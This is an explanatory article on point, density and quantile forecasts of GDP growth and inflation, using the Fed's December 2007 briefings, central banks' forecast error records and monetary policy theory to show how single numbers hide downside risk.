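# Point, density and quantile forecasts of GDP growth and inflation, and how they show downside risk

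## What does a single forecast of growth or inflation leave out?

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. GDP growth is the percentage change in that value, adjusted for changes in prices. Inflation is the rate at which the general level of prices rises. Central banks use forecasts of both when they set interest rates, and governments use them when they draw up budgets. Most published forecasts are a single number, such as growth of 2 per cent next year, which economists call a point forecast.

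Forecasters don't expect a point forecast to be exactly right. *The point of economic forecasting is the distribution*, a note from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), explains why with a pair of dice. The best single forecast of their total is 7, but 7 comes up only one time in six. A looser forecast of 7 plus or minus 2 is right two times in three. If a player wins the total in pounds but pays £3 to play, the best forecast of the winnings drops from £7 to £4. That is still well above zero, but the chance of winning nothing or losing money rises from zero to one in twelve. NIESR had in mind the 2016 Brexit referendum, when forecasters who lowered their central number for British growth also implied a higher chance of a recession, even though they did not predict one.

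Anyone can work out the probabilities for two dice by counting the 36 combinations, but a forecaster has to estimate the probabilities for an economy. A density forecast shows these estimates as a curve over all possible values of growth or inflation. The area under the curve between any two values is the estimated probability of an outcome between them. The curve also gives the quantiles of the forecast. Growth has a one-in-twenty chance of falling below the 5 per cent quantile and the same chance of exceeding the 95 per cent quantile.

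A point forecast is one number taken from such a curve, which may be the mean, the median or the mode. The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The median is the 50 per cent quantile, with outcomes above and below it equally likely. The mode is the most likely value, where the curve peaks. On a symmetric curve with one peak, all three are equal. They differ when the curve has skewness, meaning that one tail stretches further than the other. A long tail of bad outcomes is called negative skewness, and it pulls the mean below the median and the mode.

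*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) describes the econometrician's approach, which is to report the number that minimises the expected loss from being wrong. That number is the mean if the loss rises with the square of the error, the median if it rises in proportion to the error's size, and the mode if every error brings the same loss, whatever its size. A point forecast therefore combines a judgement about the economy with a judgement about which errors matter most, and a reader who sees only the number cannot recover either.

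### Two forecasts with the same mean

Suppose two forecasts of growth both have a mean of 2 per cent. Forecast A is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1 percentage point. Forecast B gives a 90 per cent chance of an ordinary year, with growth normally distributed around 2.4 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of a bad year, with growth normally distributed around −1.6 per cent. The standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points in both kinds of year. The mean of B is 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 × (−1.6) = 2.0 per cent.

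The chance of a contraction, meaning growth below zero, is about 2 per cent under A and about 10 per cent under B. Under A, growth is normally distributed and zero lies two standard deviations below the mean. Under B, zero lies three standard deviations below the centre of the ordinary state and two above the centre of the bad state, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.977, nearly all of it from the bad state.

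| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Mode | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Central 70 per cent interval | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Chance of contraction | 2% | 10% |
| 5 per cent quantile | 0.4 | −1.6 |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | −0.1 | −2.2 |
| 95 per cent quantile | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The 5 per cent quantile of growth is usually called growth-at-risk. It is 0.4 under A, a year of stagnation, and −1.6 under B, a year of recession. Growth-at-risk is the threshold below which the worst 5 per cent of outcomes fall, but it does not show how far below it they fall. For that, economists use the expected shortfall, which is the average of those outcomes. *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses "growth at risk" to mean the expected shortfall, so readers need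 to check which measure a published figure uses before comparing it with another.

The 95 per cent quantiles in the table are almost equal, so B's higher chance of a slump is not offset by a higher chance of a boom. The central 70 per cent intervals, which leave out the lowest and highest 15 per cent of outcomes, are almost equal too. B's bad state lies entirely within the lowest 15 per cent, so a forecaster who publishes a range of this width around the point forecast may seem to have dealt with uncertainty while leaving out the greater risk of a slump. B's range looks, if anything, slightly better than A's.

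Reporting the standard deviation as well would help only in part, because it does not show whether the larger risk is above or below the mean. A normal distribution with B's mean and standard deviation of 1.4 has an 8 per cent chance of contraction, not far from the true 10 per cent, but its 5 per cent quantile is about −0.4, more than a percentage point too high.

The same distinctions apply to inflation, but the tails of interest differ. For growth, people focus on the lower tail because low growth is bad and high growth is mostly welcome. A central bank can miss its inflation target in either direction, so it has reason to watch both tails.

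All these probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows at the time. The distribution of future growth given today's information is called the conditional distribution, and its shape can change as news arrives. A might describe the coming year when credit markets are calm, and B when lenders have begun to pull back. Someone who followed only the mean would see 2 per cent in both states and conclude that nothing had changed.

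### December 2007

The Federal Reserve faced a similar situation at the end of 2007. American house prices had fallen 4.5 per cent in a year on one national index, and losses on mortgage debt were spreading through the banks, but employment was still growing. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York prepared separate confidential briefings for the 11 December meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates.

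The Board staff's baseline, their central projection under stated assumptions, was for growth of 1.3 per cent in 2008. Adrian and colleagues report a 70 per cent interval of 0.1 to 2.5 per cent from the same briefing. The interval is symmetric around the baseline because the staff obtained it by running their main economic model many times with random shocks, usually in a linearised form in which good and bad shocks have equal and opposite effects. Intervals produced this way do not change with credit market conditions. A normal curve fitted to the interval gives about a one in eight chance of negative growth.

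The New York Fed's briefing, *FRBNY Blackbook* (2007), gave a central forecast of 2.3 per cent for the same year, a full percentage point above the Board staff's. This was close to the median forecast of 2.5 per cent in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll that the Philadelphia Fed conducts. Anyone comparing only these three point forecasts would have concluded that the Board staff were worried and that New York agreed with the private forecasters.

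The New York and survey densities are far apart. Adrian and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of probabilities, and the probability of negative growth in 2008 is 25 per cent under the New York staff's curve and 7 per cent under the survey's. New York's curve also resembles forecast B. Its published parameters imply a peak at about 2.4 per cent, close to the staff's central forecast, but a mean of only about 1.4 per cent. That mean is almost the same as the Board's baseline, yet the chance of contraction is about twice that implied by the Board's interval.

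The 25 and 7 per cent probabilities, like the three point forecasts, refer to growth from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2008. The other figure quoted for New York, roughly 15 per cent, comes from the bar chart in the original briefing and refers to annual-average growth, which compares average output in 2008 with average output in 2007. The probability can be lower on the annual measure because a slump late in the year barely moves the annual average but counts in full in the fourth-quarter measure.

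To convert one measure to the other, Adrian and colleagues had to read the heights of the bars off the printed chart and use a statistical model of the US economy. The 25 per cent is therefore a reconstruction made almost two decades later, and it may be too high. The New York Fed staff's own 70 per cent interval for growth in 2008 ran from 0.0 to 3.4 per cent. If the chances of growth falling above and below that interval were equal, the staff's probability of negative growth was closer to 15 per cent, even on the fourth-quarter measure. Both figures are at least double the survey's probability.

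The growth interval stretched 2.3 points below the central forecast but only 1.1 points above it. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, the staff forecast 1.7 per cent, with a symmetric interval of 1.0 to 2.4. The central forecast alone was therefore a fair account of how the New York staff saw the balance of inflation risks in December 2007, but it left out the greater downside risk they saw to growth.

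The New York economists had mostly seen credit become more expensive. According to the New York Fed briefing, the extra interest that A-rated companies paid over the government had climbed to 1.97 percentage points, slightly above its previous peak in late 2002. For banks with investment-grade ratings, the premium was 1.80 points, compared with a high of 1.52 before the 2001 recession and 1.49 after the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998. Banks were charging one another more for loans over the year-end than during the August panic. The market for asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt backed by pools of loans, was still shrinking fast, and ordinary bank lending to companies had not made up for the decline. Yet according to the same briefing, the figures for the real economy showed no significant sign of recession.

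The staff responded by lowering the lower tail of their forecast much more than the centre. Between October and December they cut their central forecast for 2008 from 2.6 to 2.3 per cent, while the lowest point of the 5 per cent quantile along their forecast path fell from −0.8 to −2 per cent. They gave more weight to a new "Credit Crunch" scenario and enlarged the shocks in all their adverse scenarios. They had already reported in the September edition of the New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* that the risks had changed more than the central forecast had.

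Adrian and colleagues attribute the gap between the New York Fed and the survey to access to information. The New York Fed trades in the markets every day and supervises the largest banks, while the survey's respondents relied mainly on conventional economic data. That is plausible, though timing probably also played a part, since much of the new turbulence came between the survey's release on 13 November and the briefing on 7 December. The Board staff had also noticed the danger. They described a credit crunch in which growth would be −0.4 per cent, but did not assign it a probability.

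The committee's choice depended on such a probability. The New York Fed staff recommended cutting the interest rate by a quarter of a point, but said a half-point cut would be reasonable for anyone who thought the credit crunch likely enough. The committee chose the quarter point. The Federal Reserve Board's *FOMC statement* (2007) told the public that growth was slowing and that strains in financial markets had increased, but gave no probabilities.

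By 9 January the Board staff had lowered their central forecast to 1.0 per cent, according to Stockton (2008), in *Forecast update*, a memo from the Board's director of research to the committee. Early in 2009 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, estimated that output had fallen by 0.8 per cent between the fourth quarter of 2007 and the fourth quarter of 2008 (BEA, 2009). That was below the bottom of the Board staff's interval, and later revisions made the fall larger. *2008 gdp statistics growth and updates by quarter*, an online compilation of the official figures, puts the fall in the final quarter alone at an annual rate of 8.5 per cent, against 3.8 per cent as first reported. It also shows output for 2008 as a whole 0.1 per cent higher than for 2007, so the choice between the annual and the fourth-quarter measure can matter a great deal.

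Both densities allowed for a year of falling output, but it was about three and a half times as likely under New York's as under the survey's. This is evidence in favour of New York's density, but a single year does not prove it right. New York's staff did not predict the recession, and their central forecast for 2008 was further from the outcome than the Board's. They had, however, recorded that the probability of a severe outcome had risen sharply within a few weeks, which their central forecast of 2.3 per cent did not reflect.

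Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2016), three economists who worked at the New York Fed, made the general claim in *Vulnerable Growth* that point forecasts ignore the risks around them and so "may paint an overly optimistic picture of the state of the economy". Whether a forecast is too optimistic depends on what kind of point forecast it is. If it is a true mean, it already gives the bad outcomes their proper weight. Forecast B's 2 per cent is then no more optimistic than forecast A's, although a reader would be wrong to take it for a safe 2 per cent. If the point forecast is the most likely outcome, as New York's central forecast roughly was, it is higher than the mean whenever the bad tail is the longer one.

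A forecast of the most likely value can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on whether the longer tail is of bad or good outcomes. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone allowed for both when they restated their claim for Liberty Street Economics in 2018, writing "overly optimistic (or pessimistic)". The reason to stress optimism is empirical. In their US data, which begin in 1973, the lower quantiles of growth over the following year drop sharply when credit becomes scarce and expensive, while the upper quantiles hardly move. If that pattern is real, a point forecast leaves out the most when financial conditions are tight, and it mainly leaves out the risk of weak growth.

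## How large are the errors of point forecasts?

The error of a point forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative error for growth means that the economy grew less than forecast. To summarise many errors in one number, most institutions use the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so one error of 4 percentage points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point.

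According to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), summer forecasts of American growth in the years 2006 to 2025 had an RMSE of 1.7 percentage points for the current year, 1.8 for the next year and 2.2 for the year after that. The figures cover American forecasting in general, because the Fed pools its own staff's forecasts with those of other government bodies and private forecasters. The typical error for the next year is as large as long-run annual growth, which the median policymaker put at 1.8 per cent in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025).

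Errors also depend heavily on the period. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts the RMSE of the Bank's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts at 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 percentage points in 2022–25. *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025), a background paper for the Fed's policymakers, found that errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were almost twice as large in 2004–24 as in 1983–2003.

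| Forecasts | Horizon | Growth error | Inflation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| American forecasters, 2006–25 | Current year | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| | Next year | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| | Year after next | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank of England, 2015–19 | One year | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| | Two years | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bank of England, 2022–25 | One year | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| | Two years | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Bank of England, 2015–25 | One year | 5.1 | 2.4 |
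| | Two years | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 1983–2003 | Four quarters | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, 2004–24 | Four quarters | 2.9 | 1.9 |

All figures are in percentage points. The survey figures are standard deviations of the errors, which are close to the RMSE when the average error is near zero.

The British growth errors for 2015–25 look far worse than the American ones mainly because of the pandemic. Every quarter, the Bank measures growth over the previous four quarters, so its figure includes both the collapse of spring 2020 and the rebound a year later. The Fed's table uses only growth from one fourth quarter to the next, and much of the American collapse had reversed by the end of 2020. The Bank leaves the pandemic out of most of its tests of growth forecasts.

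Forecasts for the euro area have also been more accurate in some periods than in others. The European Central Bank (ECB) reviewed its staff's projections since 2010 and found that they had strongly overpredicted growth during the sovereign debt crisis and had become more accurate afterwards. In *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues report that inflation errors were low in the years before the pandemic.

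The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts for most of the world's economies every spring and autumn. In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024) found that the typical errors of these forecasts shrink considerably once the year being forecast has begun. The errors shrink much less between 18 and 12 months before the end of that year, especially for inflation, so forecasters seem to learn little about a year until it is about to begin.

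### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0 per cent at the end of that year and return towards the 2 per cent target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

Bank staff later reran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices and found that these accounted for about 4 points of the 8.2-point error. Wholesale gas prices had risen by more than 600 per cent over 2021 and 2022. The staff had assumed a gas price taken from financial markets, which by the third quarter of 2022 was 77 per cent below the actual price. Higher export prices abroad explain almost 1 point more by the Bank's usual rules, and perhaps another 2 because firms passed on their costs faster and more fully than in the past. The error would have been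 larger still if the Bank had raised its interest rate by only the 0.45 points that markets expected and the forecast assumed, instead of by 5.15 points.

A forecaster in August 2021 could not have been expected to assume a war in Ukraine, but the later errors are harder to excuse. Inflation forecasts made from August 2021 onwards were on average nearly 2 percentage points too low two years ahead, and energy prices and the other assumptions explain little of that. Bank staff attribute much of it to workers seeking higher pay to make up for higher prices, and firms then raising prices again. In one of the Bank's models, this effect added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023.

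Over 2015–25, outside forecasters' errors were about 10 per cent larger than the Bank of England's one year ahead and the same size two years ahead. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters and significantly more accurate than common statistical benchmarks. The Bank has begun to change its forecasting after a review it commissioned from the former Fed chair Ben Bernanke (Bank of England, 2024).

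### Recessions and other turning points

Some of the largest errors in growth forecasts occur in recessions. The median forecast for 2008 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, was 3.3 percentage points above the first official estimate. The falls in output in 2020 also surprised forecasters. When Becker and colleagues scored growth forecasts made a year or more ahead, overprediction made up the largest part of the penalty.

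Even forecasters who tried to imagine bad outcomes have underestimated how bad they could be. Bauer and colleagues compared the alternative scenarios that Fed staff prepared between 2007 and 2019 with what happened. The scenarios covered the outcome most of the time, but none of those prepared in 2007–08 was as bad as the financial crisis.

A forecaster with little information about next year does best by staying close to the average. In June 2025, for example, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projections for growth were 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 per cent for the three years from 2025, against a long-run figure of 1.8. For inflation they were 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1 per cent, against 2.0. If forecasts always return to normal within two years, their errors will be small only in years when the economy is also close to normal, and large in other years.

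The lowest growth that any Federal Reserve policymaker projected for 2026 was 0.6 per cent. The Federal Reserve asks them for the most likely outcome, which is rarely a contraction. If a recession occurs one year in eight and gives no clear signal beforehand, a forecaster who always correctly names the most likely outcome will miss every recession. A long list of missed recessions is therefore good evidence that such forecasts cannot serve as warnings, though only weak evidence that the forecasters are incompetent.

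Forecasters can also predict downturns that do not happen. In August and November 2022 the Bank of England forecast a prolonged fall in output that never came, partly because wholesale energy prices fell much faster than it had assumed.

A large shock also causes errors in many forecasts at once. A central bank that forecasts two years ahead every quarter has about eight forecasts outstanding when a war or a pandemic begins, and all are likely to miss in the same direction. Forty quarterly errors from one decade may therefore reflect only two or three separate shocks. According to Coroneo, errors also repeat because economic relationships change and forecasters recognise the change late. The link between British wages and prices after 2021 may be an example.

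Finally, forecasters start from figures that statisticians later revise. The Bank's RMSE for growth up to the quarter in which it published the forecast rose from 0.3 percentage points in 2015–19 to 1.3 in 2022–25, and the Bank attributes part of the rise to unusually large revisions. The equivalent error for inflation was only 0.2 in the later period, since British statisticians do not revise that series. The Bank's growth forecasts also seem more accurate when compared with the first published figures than with later ones, which draw on more information.

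### Turning past errors into an interval

A forecaster can use this record to put a range around today's forecast. The procedure is to collect past errors at the same horizon, take their quantiles and add those to the new number. Suppose that the last eleven one-year-ahead forecasts of growth had these errors, in percentage points:

+0.3, −0.6, +0.9, −0.2, −4.1, +1.4, +0.1, −1.1, −0.4, +0.7, −1.8

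Sorted by absolute size, the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 4.1. The median is the sixth value, 0.7, and the 80 per cent quantile is the ninth, 1.4. If today's forecast is 1.5 per cent, the 50 per cent interval is 1.5 ± 0.7 and the 80 per cent interval is 1.5 ± 1.4.

The forecaster could also use the signed errors, whose 10 and 90 per cent quantiles are the second lowest, −1.8, and the second highest, +0.9. A third option is the forecast plus or minus the RMSE, which is 1.5 here. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this interval contains the outcome about 70 per cent of the time.

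| Method | Interval around a forecast of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent, signs ignored | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| 80 per cent, signs ignored | 0.1 to 2.9 |
| 80 per cent, signs kept | −0.3 to 2.4 |
| Plus or minus the RMSE (about 70 per cent) | 0.0 to 3.0 |

The choice of method affects how much downside risk a reader sees. In this example most of the large errors are negative, which only the method that keeps the signs shows. The RMSE is sensitive to the worst year. If that error had been −2.1 instead of −4.1, the RMSE would have fallen from 1.5 to 1.1, while the 80 per cent interval would have stayed the same under either of the other methods. Quantiles are therefore more stable, but they don't show how bad the worst year was. Eleven errors are also too few to estimate growth-at-risk, because the 5 per cent quantile would lie between the two worst errors and depend entirely on those two years.

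Becker and colleagues apply the method that ignores the signs of errors to IMF forecasts for the G7 economies, using the previous eleven errors for each country and horizon. They average neighbouring horizons where the raw errors would make the intervals narrower as the horizon lengthens. The Fed's inflation figures fall from 1.6 points for next year to 1.4 for the year after, so averaging would make both 1.5.

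Becker and colleagues chose their settings on data up to 2012 and tested the intervals on 2013–2023. The intervals contained close to the intended 50 and 80 per cent of outcomes. On a score that penalises both width and misses, the simple intervals for growth generally did better than those from three statistical models, and the ones for inflation did about as well. The simple intervals' advantage at the shortest horizon disappeared when they took the outcomes from a different official database.

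These results are good for such a simple method, but eleven years in seven closely linked economies provide few independent tests. The method did less well in 2001–2012, when its 80 per cent intervals for growth contained 76 per cent of outcomes at the shortest horizon and only 64 per cent at the longest. Those years include the financial crisis, and the intervals came mostly from errors in the calmer years before it. Keeping the signs of the errors lowered coverage to 65 and 55 per cent, probably because it requires a larger sample.

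Becker and colleagues developed the method partly because official intervals are scarce. They examined one main report from each G7 central bank, published between September 2023 and April 2024. The reports from the central banks of Canada, France, Germany and Italy did not quantify the uncertainty around their forecasts. The Bank of Japan published a range of its board members' forecasts, which measures disagreement rather than uncertainty. Only the Bank of England and the Fed published fan charts, which show probability bands around a central path.

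That count is now more than two years old. The Fed still published its bands in July 2026. Most of the other changes that Bauer and colleagues describe were moves towards scenarios. The Bank of England added scenarios to its report in May 2025. The Bank of Canada, which had dropped its fan charts years earlier, at one point published scenarios without a baseline. The ECB, which sets interest rates for France, Germany and Italy, does present estimated probabilities for inflation.

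### The Federal Reserve's bands

The Fed bases its bands on the RMSE, following a method that David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip set out in 2017. If a policymaker projects growth of 3 per cent for the current year, the Fed adds and subtracts 1.7 percentage points to get a range of 1.3 to 4.7 per cent. It estimates that growth has about a 70 per cent chance of falling within that range if risks are balanced and uncertainty is similar to that of the past twenty years.

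The range based on past forecast errors is much wider than the range of policymakers' projections. In June 2025 policymakers projected GDP growth in 2026 of between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent. The median projection of 1.6 per cent, plus or minus the historical error of 1.8 percentage points, gives a range of −0.2 to 3.4 per cent. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of a contraction is almost one in five, although no policymaker projected one.

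Such bands depend on which years' errors are used to build them. Moving the Fed's window forward by one year, from 2005–24 to 2006–25, changed only one of the six figures for growth and inflation, and only by 0.1 point. Replacing the whole window matters far more. The survey's forecast for 2008 was 3.3 points too high. Again assuming a normal distribution, the chance of an outcome that low was about 2 per cent based on the spread of errors from 1983–2003, and about 13 per cent based on the spread from 2004–24. No one could have used the second figure in 2007, because the crisis itself helped to widen the spread. A band built from past errors is therefore narrow when a crisis follows a long calm, and it widens only afterwards.

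The band's width also doesn't change when credit markets seize up, as they did in late 2007. The Fed tries to make up for this by asking policymakers whether uncertainty is higher or lower than usual and whether the risks are mainly to the upside or the downside. It publishes the balance of their answers, but not how much wider or more lopsided they think the bands should be.

Density forecasts that vary with financial conditions are meant to supply that missing information, but it may not improve the intervals. When Becker and colleagues added an index of financial stress to one of their statistical models, the model's scores did not improve consistently. However, they tested only 50 and 80 per cent intervals, not the worst 5 per cent of cases.

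## When does a policymaker need more than the central forecast?

A policymaker can choose the best policy using only the mean of the forecast if three conditions hold: the loss from missing the target rises with the square of the miss, the economy responds linearly to policy, and shocks add to the outcome by an amount that doesn't depend on policy. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved this separately in the 1950s. Economists call the result certainty equivalence, because the policymaker acts as if the mean forecast were certain to come true.

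The proof is short. Suppose that growth will be x if the central bank leaves its interest rate alone, and that each point added to the rate lowers growth by b points. After a rise of r points, growth is x − br. Nobody knows x in advance, but it has a mean of m and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of s². If the bank wants growth of g*, its expected loss is

E[(x − br − g*)²] = (m − br − g*)² + s²

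The bank cannot change s², so it does best by setting r = (m − g*)/b, which makes the other term zero. The only part of the forecast in that formula is its mean. The same is true when the bank has goals for both inflation and output. In *Risk Management in Monetary Policy*, Cieslak, Hansen and Pang (2025) derive an interest rate that depends only on how far the forecasts of inflation and output lie from their targets. It resembles the Taylor rule, the best-known formula for setting interest rates.

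Forecasts A and B from the first section both have a mean of 2 per cent, so a bank that wants growth of 2 per cent would leave its rate unchanged under either. B is worse because its greater spread raises the expected loss, but under these conditions the bank cannot change the spread.

Even then, the forecast has to be the mean, and many central banks instead publish the mode, which is the most likely outcome. B's mode is 2.4 per cent. If raising the interest rate by one point lowers growth by half a point, a bank that mistook the mode for the mean would raise its rate by 0.8 points when it should have left it unchanged. Hansen (2026) describes this as the mildest case for looking at tail risk. The risk affects policy only by shifting the mean.

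Chadha (2017) argues in *Why Forecast?* that the central forecast is also useful in practice because it gives people a number to plan on, and because rare events are far harder to predict than the usual range. He cites Paul Samuelson's remark that Wall Street had predicted more recessions than occurred, and adds that policymakers who acted only on signs of extreme danger might cause fluctuations of their own.

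### Unequal costs

Chadha also gives an everyday example of an asymmetric loss. A traveller who reaches King's Cross five minutes before the train leaves loses very little, while one who arrives five minutes after it leaves loses a good deal. A sensible traveller therefore aims to arrive early, and would rather be ten minutes early than one minute late.

A finance ministry that bases its spending plans on a growth assumption is in a similar position. Suppose that each point by which growth falls short of the assumption costs three times as much as each point by which growth exceeds it, because cutting programmes midway through the year is worse than finding money left over. Call the planning value q, and let F(q) be the probability that growth turns out below it. If the ministry raises q slightly, it adds 3 units of cost per point in the cases where growth falls short, which have probability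 F(q). It saves 1 unit per point in all other cases, which have probability 1 − F(q). At the best value of q, the two effects cancel:

3 × F(q) = 1 − F(q), so F(q) = 1/4

The ministry should plan on the 25 per cent quantile. If growth is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, that quantile is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33 per cent. In general, if a shortfall is k times as harmful as an overshoot of the same size, the ministry should plan on the 1/(k + 1) quantile. The spread now matters too. With the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, the ministry should plan on only 0.65 per cent.

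| Cost of a shortfall relative to an overshoot | Quantile to plan on | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 per cent | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 times | 25 per cent | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 9 times | 10 per cent | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 19 times | 5 per cent | 0.4 | −1.6 |

At a cost ratio of three to one, the ministry should plan on higher growth under B than under A, even though B carries the greater risk of a slump. B's slump has only a 10 per cent chance, so the 25 per cent quantile still falls in an ordinary year, and B's ordinary years are better than A's. The ministry needs to plan more cautiously under B than under A only when the ratio exceeds about seven to one. Watching the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is therefore justified only if the costs are very unequal or rise more than in proportion to the shortfall.

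Unlike the ministry, a central bank can shift the whole distribution of growth. With the same three-to-one costs and a target of 2 per cent, it should move its interest rate until growth has only a one-in-four chance of falling below 2 per cent. Under forecast A, it should aim for mean growth of 2.67 per cent, which would take a rate cut of about 1.35 percentage points if each point of the cut adds half a point to growth.

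The extra growth may bring higher inflation. In *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, a background paper for the Fed's policymakers, Garga, Herbst and colleagues (2025) point out that a loss function that penalises low employment but not high employment pushes policy towards higher employment, which affects inflation. The Fed moved in that direction in 2020, when its strategy began to emphasise shortfalls of employment. Cieslak and colleagues note that such a bias grows with the Fed's uncertainty about the economy.

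### The lower bound and the effects of policy

The economy's response is not always linear either. A central bank can cut its interest rate to about zero but not much further, since people can hold cash instead. Suppose the rate needed to keep output at its potential next year is certain to be 1 per cent. The bank sets that rate and output is at its potential. Now suppose the rate needed is equally likely to be 4 or −2 per cent, which has the same mean. If it is 4, the bank sets 4 and output is again at its potential. If it is −2, the bank can cut only to zero, so its rate is 2 points too high. If each excess point lowers output by 1 per cent, output falls 2 per cent below potential. The expected shortfall is 1 per cent, because output does not rise above potential in the first case to offset the loss in the second.

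Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Management for Monetary Policy Near the Zero Lower Bound*, worked out what such a bank should do before it knows which case will arise. Households and firms that fear a slump next year spend less and raise prices less this year, so the bank should set a lower rate now. If inflation and output also tend to persist, a somewhat stronger economy now makes the bank less likely to hit the lower bound later. In simulations of the American economy in early 2015, when the Fed's rate had been near zero for over six years, the best policy delayed the first increase by two to three quarters. The bank then had to be ready to raise rates quickly as the risk fell.

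The models leave out other policy tools, such as large-scale bond purchases. If those worked as well as rate cuts, the lower bound would pose no special risk and the argument for delay would fail. Evans and colleagues consider them weaker and less predictable than rate cuts. That seems fair, but the right length of delay then depends on how much weaker they are.

Other nonlinearities can justify higher interest rates. Garga and colleagues cite studies in which inflation responds differently to the economy when unemployment is very low. If inflation rises more steeply then, an unexpected boom raises it more than an equally unexpected slump lowers it.

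A central bank may also be unsure how strongly its own decisions affect the economy. William Brainard showed in 1967 that this kind of uncertainty usually calls for smaller moves. Suppose that the bank wants to raise growth by 1 point, and that each point cut from its rate adds 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected loss from a cut of c points is

(1 − 0.5c)² + 0.0625c²

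The second term is the extra variance that the cut creates, which grows with the size of the cut. The loss is smallest at c = 1.6, where the bank expects to close four fifths of the gap. If the bank were sure of the effect, it would cut by 2 points.

Brainard's result is the standard argument for moving interest rates gradually, but it has exceptions. According to Garga and colleagues, a central bank that doesn't know how persistent inflation is should respond forcefully when inflation moves far from its target, because if persistence is high, inflation would keep missing the target. Gradual moves can also unsettle inflation expectations if households and firms look far ahead. A central bank therefore needs to know what the uncertainty is about, because the fact that uncertainty has risen is little help in deciding which way to move its rate, or how far.

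### Greenspan's insurance

Alan Greenspan, Fed chair from 1987 to 2006, rejected certainty equivalence as a guide to practice. In *Monetary Policy under Uncertainty*, Greenspan (2003) said its assumptions "are never met in the real world". He argued that policymakers should consider the whole distribution of outcomes, then judge the probabilities, costs and benefits under each possible policy. He called this risk management and argued for it again to the American Economic Association in January 2004.

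Greenspan's main example was the autumn of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. The Fed's policymakers thought that the American economy was growing satisfactorily and would probably continue to do so without their help. They cut interest rates anyway, because the default had a small chance of severely disrupting financial markets. Greenspan described the cut as insurance, with a higher risk of future inflation as the premium. He thought the premium was low then because global competition kept firms from passing on higher labour costs. According to the Money and Banking blog post *GDP at Risk*, forecasts of prices and output and their standard deviations stayed roughly the same that autumn, but the probability of a very bad outcome rose.

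Insurance of this kind differs from planning on a low quantile because the policymaker hopes to make the disaster less likely. In forecast B, the ordinary and bad states are 4 points apart, so a bad state with probability p adds p(1 − p) × 4² to the variance of growth. If a rate cut could halve p from 10 to 5 per cent, this addition would fall from 1.44 to 0.76. Even with a quadratic loss, that reduction would be worth as much as correcting a miss of 0.8 points in mean growth, so a bank that was on target would accept mean growth up to 0.8 points too high to achieve it. Certainty equivalence fails here because the bank can change the spread, which it previously had to take as given. Cieslak and colleagues interpret Greenspan's insurance in this way.

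Kilian and Manganelli (2008), in *The Central Banker as a Risk Manager*, made Greenspan's view testable. Their central banker tries to keep inflation, and the gap between output and its potential, within set bounds. In a simple version, the loss is zero inside the bounds. Outside them, it is the distance from the nearer bound, raised to a power and multiplied by a weight, with a separate power and weight for each side. The powers measure risk aversion, because a higher power gives more importance to outcomes far outside the bounds. The banker sets the interest rate to balance the risks on the two sides.

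The earlier rules are special cases of this one. If both powers are 1 and the bounds meet at a single target, the banker balances the probabilities of missing on either side, as in the quantile derivation. If both powers are 2 and the weights are equal, the banker responds only to the mean, as in the Taylor rule.

Kilian and Manganelli estimated the Fed's preferences from inflation and output under Greenspan and rejected the hypothesis that they were quadratic and symmetric. The balance of upside and downside risks described the Fed's decisions better than the expected values of inflation and the output gap did. This is evidence of how the Fed acted, but it does not prove that the Fed was right. An asymmetric response also need not come from asymmetric preferences, because a policymaker with a symmetric loss would respond asymmetrically if the economy were nonlinear.

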